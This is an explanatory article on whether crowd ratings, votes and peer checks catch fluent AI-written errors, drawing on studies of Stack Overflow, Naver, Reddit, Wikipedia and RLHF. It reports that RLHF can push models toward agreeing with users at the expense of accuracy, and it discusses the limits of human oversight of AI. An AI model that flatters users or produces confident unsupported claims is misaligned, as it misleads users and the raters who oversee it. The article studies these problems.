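# Can crowd rating systems catch fluent AI-written errors?

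## How crowd ratings work and why fluent errors are hard for them

A crowd rating system combines many people's votes, ratings or edits into a verdict on a piece of content. Question-and-answer sites use such systems to decide which answer to show first, scientific conferences to choose papers, and AI companies to train chatbots. Most of the designs date from a time when bad text usually looked bad. Language models have since made fluent errors common. A fluent error is a false or unsupported statement in writing that is well organised, confident and free of surface signs of poor quality.

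Raters who only read a text don't reliably catch fluent errors, and adding more such raters doesn't fix this and can make it worse. Crowds do better when the falsehood is evident from the text itself, or when some raters look things up and their findings affect the rating. One reason fluent errors are hard to catch is that people tend to take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Another is that voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but a fluent error tends to lead many people to the same mistake.

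### From ratings to verdicts

The simplest rule is the net vote. Reddit and Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers) let users vote a post up or down, and posts with more upvotes than downvotes tend to rise. Voting takes a second and requires no explanation, so an upvote can mean that the post was correct, helpful, or just pleasant to read. Star averages have the same problem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. The book that drew the most suspicion of AI authorship still had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews raised that suspicion.

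Other systems ask raters to pick the better of two texts. A statistical model then turns thousands of these choices into a ranking, which is how the public website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models. Each comparison records only which answer the rater preferred, so an answer can win even when both are wrong.

Journals and conferences assign a few reviewers, who have weeks to give scores with written reasons, and an editor makes the decision. Wikipedia mostly does without scores, and a sentence survives if other editors leave it alone. In Community Notes, a programme on X, contributors write and rate notes that add context to posts. *Trust the crowd* describes how a note appears on a post once a diverse group of users has agreed that it helps. The scoring rule, called a "bridging algorithm", rewards agreement between raters who usually disagree. YouTube, Meta and TikTok have since tried similar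 schemes. Such a rule guards against one faction outvoting another, but it offers less protection against a mistake that both factions make.

For fluent errors, the choice of formula probably matters less than the time, skill and access a rater needs to check a claim rather than judge how it reads. Passing voters rarely check claims, and although peer reviewers can, neither voting nor peer review requires anyone to do so.

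### Ratings in AI training and oversight

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the standard version, developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a score that predicts those choices. They usually assume that a rater prefers an output with score $a$ to one with score $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(a-b)})$. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. No step requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of the raters. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher, and the language model is trained to produce answers like it. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier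 findings that RLHF can push models towards agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge unaided. Someone who cannot check a long proof or a large program might get help from a critic model, an AI system that points out possible flaws, or might judge a debate between two AI systems arguing for opposing answers. In these versions a person still gives the verdict, so the flaws in human ratings remain except where the help corrects them. The hope is that assistance will reduce the effort of checking faster than better AI makes errors harder to see.

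### Authorship, liking and error

Studies of people reading AI text measure at least three things: whether readers can tell that a machine wrote it, whether they like it, and whether they notice its errors. A finding that people can't spot AI text therefore doesn't show that they can't spot AI mistakes.

Authorship has been studied the most. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were reliably above 50%. That count somewhat overstates how badly people did, because Ramos computed the margins of error from the number of raters, and some studies had very few. Two raters of application statements for a physical therapy course scored 97% and 99%, but their result still doesn't count as reliably above 50%. Ramos also screened only the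 first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, from a single database. Even so, average accuracy across the studies of application statements, essays and manuscripts was only 58%.

Some readers do much better. Russell and colleagues (2025) tested frequent users of language models, whose majority vote misclassified only 1 of 300 articles, according to *Assessing Classical Machine Learning and Transformer-based Approaches for Detecting AI-Generated Research Text* (2025). Warning people also seems to help. In a small conversation study in Ramos's review, accuracy was 85% among participants who knew their partner might be a chatbot and 52% among those who didn't.

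These findings tell us little about whether people notice errors, because studies in the review had to ask people which items came from a machine but didn't have to include any false statements. Knowing that a machine wrote something also doesn't establish whether it is true. A machine's paraphrase of a true story isn't misinformation, as Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) point out in *Can Humans Tell?*, and a rater can be certain that a chatbot wrote an answer without knowing which of its claims is false. Loth and colleagues therefore gave their 1,054 participants separate sliders for "human or machine" and "legitimate or fake". But they had checked the AI-written items for factual consistency to avoid confusing reactions to style with the detection of made-up facts, so their results don't measure whether people notice errors either.

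Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, offer more direct evidence that the abilities are separate, and some encouragement for crowds. They gave each of 99 Polish students one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4 in matching style. On a seven-point credibility scale, the accurate dialogue scored 5.30, one with claims such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain" scored 3.73, and one with invented electromagnetic fields in the muscles scored 3.36. Students who were more willing to admit that their own health beliefs might be wrong were more sceptical of the two inaccurate dialogues, but no better at recognising AI involvement. So people can reject false AI text without identifying its source. However, these were fairly easy errors that a reader could dismiss without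 looking anything up. Students' stated willingness to share also did not differ significantly between the three versions, which is a little worrying because sharing is closer to an upvote than a credibility rating is.

How much readers like a text depends on more than the text itself. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers could not reliably tell human-written, AI-edited and AI-written research abstracts apart, but when the researchers disclosed authorship, 55% chose the AI-edited ones. Conversely, Dibia found that Amazon reviewers often call writing "AI-generated" to complain that it is shallow or generic, not to claim that AI wrote it.

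Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, measured all three abilities on one set of medical answers. Physicians first graded the AI answers for accuracy. About 100 lay participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right 50% to 53% of the time. Another group, which didn't know the sources, judged whether the answers were valid. They accepted 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. On average, they also found the low-accuracy AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, and at least as satisfying. The 87% is close to a false approval rate (the share of wrong items that raters accept as right), but the low-accuracy group included answers that the physicians had marked as doubtful rather than wrong.

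*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner measure of how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' own internal probabilities. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without making them better at telling right from wrong. The models were early ones (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) and most participants lacked expertise in the questions, but crowd raters usually lack it too.

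### Why easy reading passes for truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the ease with which a person takes in information. *Processing of veracity cues* describes a well-known experiment in which Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people true and false statements in print that was either easy to read (black on white) or hard to read (yellow on white). People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate of chance and the easy ones true more often, regardless of whether they were true. Rhyme has a similar effect. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* includes an experiment in which people judged rhyming aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones. *Make It Short and Easy* notes that fluency also makes people like things more, so one feature of a text can raise both its popularity and its apparent truth, and a site that counts upvotes can't separate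 the two.

Ink colour and rhyme are very different from a well-argued paragraph, so extending the result to polished prose requires a further argument. Zhang and colleagues borrow one from economics and biology, that a signal is trustworthy when it is too hard to fake. Before generative AI, articulate prose usually required education and editing, so polish was an imperfect but tolerably reliable sign that the writer knew something. Competent and incompetent writers produced visibly different text, which economists call a separating equilibrium. Now both can produce equally polished text with almost no effort (a pooling equilibrium), so polish is no longer much evidence of knowledge.

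To test whether readers still have the habit, Zhang and colleagues wrote false academic summaries, including one about silk production under a fictional "Hua Dynasty", and matched them to true ones in length, tone and apparent scholarship. When the texts had no label, 81 lay readers rated the false ones 6.28 out of 10 for truth on average and the accurate one 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .43). However, the accurate text in this condition was always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha, so the difference in topics could have hidden some ability to tell true from false.

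When the researchers added an accurate sidebar showing how many claims had been verified, ratings fell to 3.93 for fabrications and rose to 8.08 for accurate text. Readers were willing to use evidence once someone else had checked the claims.

### What adding raters does

The classic argument that a large group can make up for weak individual judgment is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, greater than one half, and the voters are independent, meaning that one voter's being right doesn't change the probability that another is. Then the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows and approaches certainty.

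We can see why by adding two voters to an odd-sized group. They can change the result only when the existing majority rests on a single vote. Then they turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability proportional to $(1-p)p^2$, and a right one into a wrong one with probability proportional to $p(1-p)^2$. The first is larger exactly when $p$ exceeds one half, so when $p$ is below one half, every added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

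Take 11 independent raters who are each right about ordinary text 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 92% of the time. Now suppose a fluent error lowers each rater's chance to 40%:

| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 92% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | about 25% | about 2% |

The 40% is only an illustration, but it may not be pessimistic. If all the low-accuracy medical answers count as wrong, participants in the validity experiment by Shekar and colleagues were right about them only 13% of the time.

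Overall accuracy can hide a crowd's failure on fluent errors. If one item in ten is a fluent error and the rest are ordinary, a single rater is right 67% of the time, a majority of 11 about 85%, and a majority of 101 about 90%. Someone who saw only these totals would conclude that bigger crowds are better, but accuracy on the fluent errors falls from 40% with a single rater to 2% with a majority of 101.

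The other condition, independence, fails more often than people expect. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that secret ballots stop voters from copying one another but don't make their mistakes independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances. Raters all read the same text, so if its polish misleads one of them, it will probably mislead others too. Their errors are then correlated, meaning that raters tend to make mistakes on the same items.

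The encyclopedia entry also describes a dilemma that closely fits fluent errors. In theory, we can restore independence by considering only cases with the same shared influences, such as equally misleading evidence. But when the evidence is misleading, voters are likely to be wrong more often than right, so the competence condition fails instead.

A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) applies to AI judges, gives a sense of how much correlation costs. If $n$ raters make errors with an average pairwise correlation of $r$, they are worth about

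$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent raters. With 100 raters and a correlation of just 0.1, the answer is about 9. With 1,000 raters it is still just under 10, because the value can never exceed $1/r$.

Researchers have mostly applied this arithmetic to panels of AI models that grade text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) found correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between AI judges' scores, which caps a panel of any size at roughly two independent votes. Human raters are presumably more varied than AI judges. The formula also describes only how much averaging reduces noise, so nine independent raters who are each right 40% of the time will still usually reach the wrong answer.

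### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

This does not mean that lay crowds are generally bad at judging truth. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), which predates the spread of fluent AI text, compared 1,128 Americans from an online labour market with three professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. The fact-checkers researched each article, while the lay raters spent about 36 seconds on each.

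The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When lay raters could see the publisher's name, the average rating of a politically balanced crowd of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, a difference within the margin of error. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66. This comparison slightly favors the crowd, since the average of three fact-checkers is a steadier target than any one of them. But crowds also did well on a second measure. Given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time, or 83% without the publisher's name. Individual participants often misjudged the articles, but averaging worked because enough of their mistakes offset one another, much as Condorcet's argument requires.

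The raters, working in early 2020, saw only a headline and a lede (the opening lines), and half of them also saw the publisher's name. Facebook had supplied the articles, using algorithms that favoured widely shared posts, civic and health topics, and content that its models predicted to be false or misleading. Allen and colleagues describe the headlines as mostly implausible. The crowd also did worse where the professional fact-checkers disagreed. The 86% figure rose to about 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers gave the same verdict, and fell to between 74% and 78% for the rest. The raters were judging whether a short and often sensational claim sounded right, which is a different task from finding one false sentence in a long, sober and well-written article.

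## Stack Overflow, Naver and Reddit: upvotes on AI-written posts

On 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators banned answers written with it because the site's usual checks had stopped working. This happened on a site where upvotes ought to catch fluent errors more easily than on most, because most voters can program and can often test an answer by running the code.

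Stack Overflow's *Temporary policy* (2022) was a response to ChatGPT answers that were often wrong but usually looked as though they might be good, and were very easy to produce. Many people posted them without the expertise or willingness to check them first. Recognising a bad one often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject. Thousands arrived within days, and the moderators wrote that they had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure".

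This could happen even if every voter was careful. With ChatGPT, a convincing answer took seconds to write, but checking one took as long as before. Expert voters have limited time, and the votes on any answer they don't check come from people who mostly judge how it reads.

The moderators therefore acted against users instead of individual posts. They would sanction anyone they believed had used ChatGPT after the ban, even if the posts would otherwise have been acceptable. In effect, they checked whether a machine had written an answer instead of whether it was correct, which they hoped would be much faster.

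The moderators called the ban temporary because only some of them had been around that weekend, and they didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent rule. The ban is still in force. The July 2026 version of Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) extends it from ChatGPT to all generative AI. As in 2022, it covers everything users post except their profile text. Users may not even have an AI reword their own answers. According to the current text, spotting a bad answer takes "significant" expertise in the subject, up from "at least some" in the 2022 text.

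Stack Overflow is part of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that lets each site set its own rule on AI. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes a trial on some of the network's other sites, in which an "Answer Assistant" drafts replies to unanswered questions and the site hides each draft until the community has verified it. Ordinary voting sites show posts immediately and leave any checking until later.

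Stack Overflow now has far fewer new posts to check. Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports that new questions fell from 207,169 in March 2014 to 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. The people best able to check posts are leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found high-reputation users withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

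### How well programmers checked ChatGPT's answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) quantified the moderators' complaint in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* They gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and compared its answers sentence by sentence with the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials. They found at least one error in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The rate was 45% for the most-viewed questions and 58% for the least-viewed.

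Few of the errors in the code were obvious at a glance. Only 2% were syntax errors, while 48% were faulty logic and 39% were misused or invented functions. One user asked why the file upload area on a web page wasn't working. ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and other irrelevant matters, but the fix was to give the upload field a proper identifier. Kabir and colleagues also compared the wording of 2,000 pairs of answers. ChatGPT's answers were more formal and confident, while human authors warned more often about a solution's side effects.

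The labelling took about 216 person-hours, or roughly 25 minutes per answer. That includes time spent marking repetition and other faults of style, so checking correctness alone would take less. But no site can expect a passing voter to spend even five minutes on an answer.

The second part of the study tested whether programmers would notice the errors. Kabir and colleagues recruited 12 people by word of mouth: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer. They drew eight questions at random from the 517, and ChatGPT had answered five of these incorrectly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in the same format and in random order. They rated both for correctness and quality, said which they preferred, and guessed which came from ChatGPT. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but couldn't look up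 the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Everyone used the full 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or around two minutes per answer.

On the whole, the raters favoured the human answers, rating them 4.41 out of 5 for correctness against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. But they preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of those answers contained misinformation. When an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39.34% of the time.

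Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. The observed 77% could easily differ from that by chance, since there were only 56 comparisons and participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in about a third of them. But there is no sign that participants favoured ChatGPT's answers mainly when they were correct. Multiplying 77% by the share of comparisons ChatGPT won suggests that programmers preferred a wrong ChatGPT answer to a human one in about 27% of all comparisons.

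A vote among these 12 people would probably have put the human answer first on most questions. The 39% miss rate matters more on the live site, where a wrong answer may have no good answer next to it. A majority of 11 such programmers would catch about 77% of the wrong answers if every error were equally hard to spot and the raters were independent. But participants often missed errors that they could confirm only by running code or going through long documentation, and additional voters with two minutes each would tend to miss the same ones.

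The same participants identified ChatGPT's answer 80.75% of the time, usually from its formal language, structure or length. They were better at recognizing machine-written answers than at spotting errors in them, and evidently didn't check hard enough even when they suspected a machine had written the answer.

Seven of the 12 participants said they believed wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical and the solutions were complete and easy to read. This fits people's tendency to judge text as true when it is easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in answers about it, but with so few participants they could have detected only a strong relationship.

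The 52% error rate is out of date, because GPT-3.5 is an early model and its successors program far better. In December 2025 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that the tool had written all of his code for the past month, according to a news round-up in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. This shows how much one expert relies on AI rather than how often it errs, but it is hard to imagine anyone working that way with a model that was wrong half the time. The share of errors that readers miss may not have fallen, because the mistakes a better model still makes are presumably harder to see.

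### Real votes and the detection of AI answers

*Investigating the Relative Impact of Generative AI vs. Humans*, a 2024 conference paper by Shan, Pienta and Thatcher, examined 60,668 answers posted on Stack Overflow in the five days between ChatGPT's release and the ban. It used an automatic detector to flag answers as AI-written, then compared scores while adjusting for who had posted each answer and which question it addressed. Flagged answers scored 0.02 votes lower, in a sample where the average score was 0.23. At face value, that is one vote fewer for every 50 answers, which would be a faint sign that voters noticed something.

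Even this is doubtful, because OpenAI built the detector to recognise text from GPT-2, a much older model. Shan and colleagues mention that it needs at least 250 characters, but the texts in their sample averaged 28 words, which is usually well under that length. The detector flagged more than a quarter of the answers, and the flagged ones were about seven words shorter than the others, whereas Kabir and colleagues found ChatGPT's answers longer than human ones. The "AI" group probably contains a large number of human-written answers, so the small difference in votes is weak evidence of how voters treated ChatGPT.

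Moderators also had to recognise AI text to enforce the ban. In May 2023 the company that runs Stack Exchange told them to stop acting on most suspicions of AI use, arguing that their judgments were often wrong and biased against non-native English speakers. The moderators went on strike, and the settlement included an agreement to test their accuracy. The company tested them on screenshots of single posts, without the question or any information about the user. Moderators objected that they normally rely on that context.

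Two members of the network therefore built their own test and reported it on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss how the network is run. They set up an imitation question-and-answer site with some posts written by people years before ChatGPT and others that the two members had generated with 2023 chatbots. Participants could see the question, the time of each post, its revision history and the user's other posts. The 33 participants, 11 of them serving moderators, made 1,310 judgments. Their average accuracy was 82%, on a scale that gave partial credit for near misses, and moderators did no better than other participants.

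Participants were more likely to miss AI writing than to suspect it wrongly. They judged wholly AI-generated posts to be human-written in 120 of 525 cases, and suspected any use of AI in human-written posts in 54 of 655. Another user counted 256 correct accusations and 8 false ones among the verdicts of AI authorship in which the participant was confident.

These results are much better than the near-chance accuracy in most of the text studies Ramos reviewed, and context is a likely reason. A moderator has plenty of evidence when a user who wrote short, hasty replies for years starts posting polished essays minutes apart. But the participants were volunteers, and the two designers call themselves amateurs and warn against firm conclusions.

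Even perfect detection would have shown only who or what wrote an answer, not whether it was correct. In December 2022, authorship was a reasonable proxy for correctness because so many ChatGPT answers were wrong. As models improve, a rule based on authorship removes more correct answers for each wrong one, and it never addressed fluent errors that people write.

### A million answers on Naver

Large numbers of AI answers stay up on Naver Knowledge iN, South Korea's most popular question-and-answer site. In *LLMs Killed Q&A Stars?*, Shin and Son (2026) ran 1.46 million answers from late 2020 to the third quarter of 2025 through a detector that combined three existing methods. It flagged 75,558 of them, or about 5%, as AI-written. The flagged share was tiny before ChatGPT, peaked at 27% in the third quarter of 2023, and then varied between 8% and 21%.

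Readers can vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can select the best one. The two groups of answers fared much alike:

| | Flagged as AI-written | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average upvotes | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Average downvotes | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Selected by the asker | 42.8% | 43.9% |
| Average length | 131 words | 77 words |

Shin and Son conclude that there is no clear difference in how users reacted. That is fair for upvotes and selections but seems too cautious for downvotes, since the flagged answers received 40% fewer and the margins of error don't come close to overlapping. Comments on the flagged answers were also slightly more positive. Few readers seem to have complained about AI. Shin and Son read the 100 most negative comments on flagged answers and found 16 that said a language model had written the answer.

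The detector was much better than the one in the Hawaii study. In tests it wrongly flagged just under 1% of human answers and missed about 1.5% of AI answers. But because human answers are much more common, about 13,700 of the flagged answers, or 18%, are human if these rates hold for the whole collection. That would make the two groups' votes look more alike than they are, but not by enough to hide a large difference.

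More seriously, nobody checked whether the answers were right. Suppose that AI and human answers are both right 90% of the time, and that voters give right answers an average of 1.6 upvotes and wrong ones 0.6. Both groups then average 1.5 upvotes. They would also both average 1.5 if AI answers were right only 60% of the time and human answers 90%, but voters couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones and gave both kinds an average of 1.5. Equal averages therefore don't show whether voters can catch errors.

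To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to have experts mark a sample of the answers as right or wrong, then check whether the right ones had received more votes. They would need to make this comparison among the AI-written answers alone as well as across the whole site, because voters might catch clumsy human mistakes but miss fluent ones. The asker's selection can't replace expert marking, since people usually ask because they don't know the answer. They may find out later if they try the advice, but many will have chosen by then.

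Human answers on Naver are also a weak benchmark. Users with expert status can sell consultations there. Shin and Son had an AI model sort a sample of answers by purpose, and it classed about 22% of the human answers as advertising or marketing, compared with 16% of the flagged ones. An AI answer can match the average human answer in votes partly because some human answers are sales pitches. Expert badges were also somewhat more common among people who posted flagged answers (14%) than among those who posted other answers (10%). Some of these experts may have checked or corrected the AI's text before posting it, and the badge itself may attract votes.

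### Engagement on LinkedIn

On LinkedIn, AI-assisted posts get slightly more engagement (reactions plus comments) than others. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, scored 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with a detector that estimates, from 0 to 1, how heavily AI had written or edited a text. For the main analysis, they compared posts by the same author so that popular authors who use AI wouldn't distort the result. Each 0.1 rise in the AI score was associated with 1.5% more engagement. If that holds along the whole scale, a fully AI-written post gets about 16% more engagement than one written without AI.

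Most of the advantage came from features that a person could have produced without AI. Length accounted for about 60% of it and the smaller number of links for another 34%. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for these and eight other features, the AI score was no longer detectably related to overall engagement. Readers seem to have responded to longer posts with fewer links, which AI helps people write.

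On LinkedIn, each 0.1 rise in the AI score made a post 12% less likely to contain a link, and posts with links received 17% less engagement than the same author's posts without them. Some of those links were surely advertisements, and a reader who follows a link may not come back to press "like". But the result is still a little troubling, because a link is the easiest way for an author to let readers check a claim.

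As with Naver, we can't tell from the data whether readers rewarded accuracy. Wu and colleagues measured only engagement, and a comment that corrects a false claim raises the total just as praise does. The data also don't prove that AI caused the increase, since authors may use it mainly for posts they care about. Authors whose AI use rose over time did gain 5.6% in engagement per post, but they also posted 10.7% more often, so they may have been putting more effort into LinkedIn generally.

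### The food-delivery hoax on Reddit

We know that the crowd was wrong about a Reddit post from January 2026, because it was a hoax. An anonymous user, who claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a food-delivery company, said that the company cheated customers and drivers. The most shocking allegation was that it gave each driver a "desperation score". Drivers who quickly accepted badly paid orders would supposedly stop seeing well-paid ones, because the company knew that they would work for less. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that the post received 86,000 upvotes and reached Reddit's front page, and that a screenshot on X drew more than 36 million views.

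Readers could check almost nothing in the post, because it named no company, its author was anonymous, and the alleged score was inside private software. The story was also easy to believe because delivery companies had a record of misconduct, including DoorDash's taking of drivers' tips and a secret Uber system for evading law enforcement. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, attributes the post's reach partly to a widespread and well-founded belief that algorithms are cheating consumers. She adds that some news outlets treated the allegations as credible. Some readers may have upvoted the post only because it fit what they already believed about these companies, or because they wanted more people to see it.

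Some readers did find clues. One asked what software engineer would use library wifi to stay anonymous, as the poster claimed to be doing. Others noticed that the post was in much better English than the poster's replies to comments. But only people who read the comments would learn any of this. A sceptic could lower the total by only one vote, however good the reason. Most people who saw the screenshot on X would have seen neither the comments nor the later votes.

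Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, exposed the hoax by getting evidence that voters didn't have. Newton asked the poster for proof of employment. The poster sent a photograph of an Uber Eats badge and, the next day, an 18-page "confidential" document full of charts and formulas about the scoring system. Newton admits that the document fooled him at first because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. The document also confirmed every other allegation in the post, including those unrelated to the scoring system, and included a proposal to listen through drivers' phones for crying and arguments.

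Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect SynthID, an invisible watermark in images made by Google's tools. Gemini's check indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster ended the conversation and later deleted the account they had used. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company read the document and pointed out that such companies write narrow reports on single experiments and don't put sinister plans on paper. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that the post was about them or that they did what it described.

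Three decisive checks showed that the supporting evidence was fake: a private conversation, a watermark test on an image that Reddit's readers had never seen, and an expert's reading of a document that wasn't public. The evidence that AI also wrote the original post is weaker, and rests mainly on the post being much better written than the replies.

Newton points out that the work involved would once have made the document convincing, since hardly anyone would write 18 technical pages to trick a reporter. Producing such a document now takes minutes. Reporters face the same imbalance as Stack Overflow's moderators. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that people can now slow reporters down with fabricated evidence good enough to need investigating.

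### Pooling clues on r/RealOrAI

The Reddit community r/RealOrAI tries to use the clues that a vote count leaves out. Members post pictures, videos or sound clips, and others discuss whether each is real or AI-made. Anyone who says "AI" has to give a reason. After 12 hours, a bot publishes a score for the community's overall opinion, and since February 2026 it has added a short summary of the arguments.

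Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, measured how often the community was right on 285 posts whose submitters already knew the answer and were testing the others. The submitters sent the answer privately to the bot, which revealed it only after the discussion. The community was right on 72.3% of these posts. Since 166 of the 285 were real, always answering "real" would have scored 58%, so the discussion helped moderately.

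The community wrongly called 55 real items AI-made and missed 24 AI-made ones. Over the year, the odds that it would wrongly call a real item AI-made rose by about 16% a month. It also became better at catching AI-made items, though that trend fell just short of statistical significance. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so members apparently became more likely to call any item AI-made, whether or not it was.

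The 285 posts are under a third of the 898 that submitters marked as tests. The others lacked a confirmed answer, enough early comments, or both. Submitters also choose what to post and presumably prefer items that will fool people, which would make the test harder than everyday browsing. The correct answer is whatever the submitter told the bot, so some may be wrong.

About 70% of the reasoning in the comments relied on how an item looked or sounded, such as odd hands or lighting. Only 4% involved tracing the item to its source, which is usually much stronger evidence. In the bot's summaries, however, tracing appeared 4.3 times as often as in individual comments. Elmas takes this as a sign that pooling comments filters out weak clues, though the bot writes the summaries and may have done some of the filtering. Either way, one person who finds the original photograph can influence what everyone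 else reads, which they couldn't do with an upvote.

The community judges only whether media are AI-made, not whether claims are true. Its members might well have recognised the fake Uber Eats badge if someone had posted it, but they could not have found out whether a delivery company was scoring its drivers on how desperate they were.

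## Wikipedia and conference peer review: citations that do not support the text

Wikipedia editors and conference reviewers are supposed to check claims against evidence, which few voters on Reddit or Naver do. Yet both groups have let through many citations to sources that don't support the text or don't exist, which anyone could have discovered by looking them up. Most of these citations seem to have gotten through because nobody checked them, not because someone checked and was fooled.

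### How unsupported text survives on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to trace information to a reliable published source. Editors can't add a fact, even one they are certain of, until such a source has published it. Quotations need a citation in the text, as does any statement that someone has challenged or probably will challenge. When the cited source doesn't contain a claim, editors say that the claim "fails verification", even if it may be true.

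Most Wikipedia edits appear immediately and are checked later, if at all. Software removes obvious vandalism, volunteers look through recent changes, and anyone can delete a sentence, tag it as doubtful or propose deleting the whole article. But nobody has to open a source before the text that cites it goes live, and readers can't tell from the text how many editors, if any, have checked a sentence.

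Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes how much AI-written text can get into Wikipedia. The organisation runs training programmes, mostly in university courses, that bring in about 19% of the English Wikipedia's new active editors. It used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to check all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or about 6%, and none dated from before ChatGPT. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

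More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because they included a plausible sentence that cited a real, relevant-sounding source that didn't contain the information. This problem was harder to spot than invented sources, which staff had expected to find but which appeared in only 7% of the flagged articles. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

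Most of the text that staff later removed had seemed acceptable on a quick read. Staff spent far longer cleaning up than the participants had probably spent writing, and Wiki Education concluded that researching and writing such articles from scratch would be quicker than verifying them.

Wiki Education staff proposed deleting some articles that they considered beyond repair, and other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of those proposals. These editors may have thought that the subjects deserved articles even if the text was bad, but they kept text that staff considered entirely made up. We can't calculate a false approval rate from the review because Wiki Education doesn't report how many bad sentences other editors had already removed, or how long the remaining ones had been up.

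### Would human-written articles have passed?

Staff checked only the flagged articles, so we don't know how many of the other 2,900 would have failed too. People wrote text that failed verification before ChatGPT. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022) tested software on citations that had already failed, many of which linked to something too general, such as a newspaper's website instead of a particular article.

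*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a baseline. The researchers split the text of 1,485 Wikipedia biographies into small claims and used the AI model GPT-4o-mini to compare claims with their cited sources where those were freely available online. The model classified 26.5% of the claims in the articles' main text as unsupported. On a test set of 160 claims, its labels agreed with those of human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

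This figure makes the "two-thirds" finding less impressive, because ordinary articles might fail Wiki Education's review just as often if one unsupported sentence was enough to fail. If each cited claim in an ordinary article independently has a 26.5% chance of being unsupported, an article with five cited claims has a 79% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

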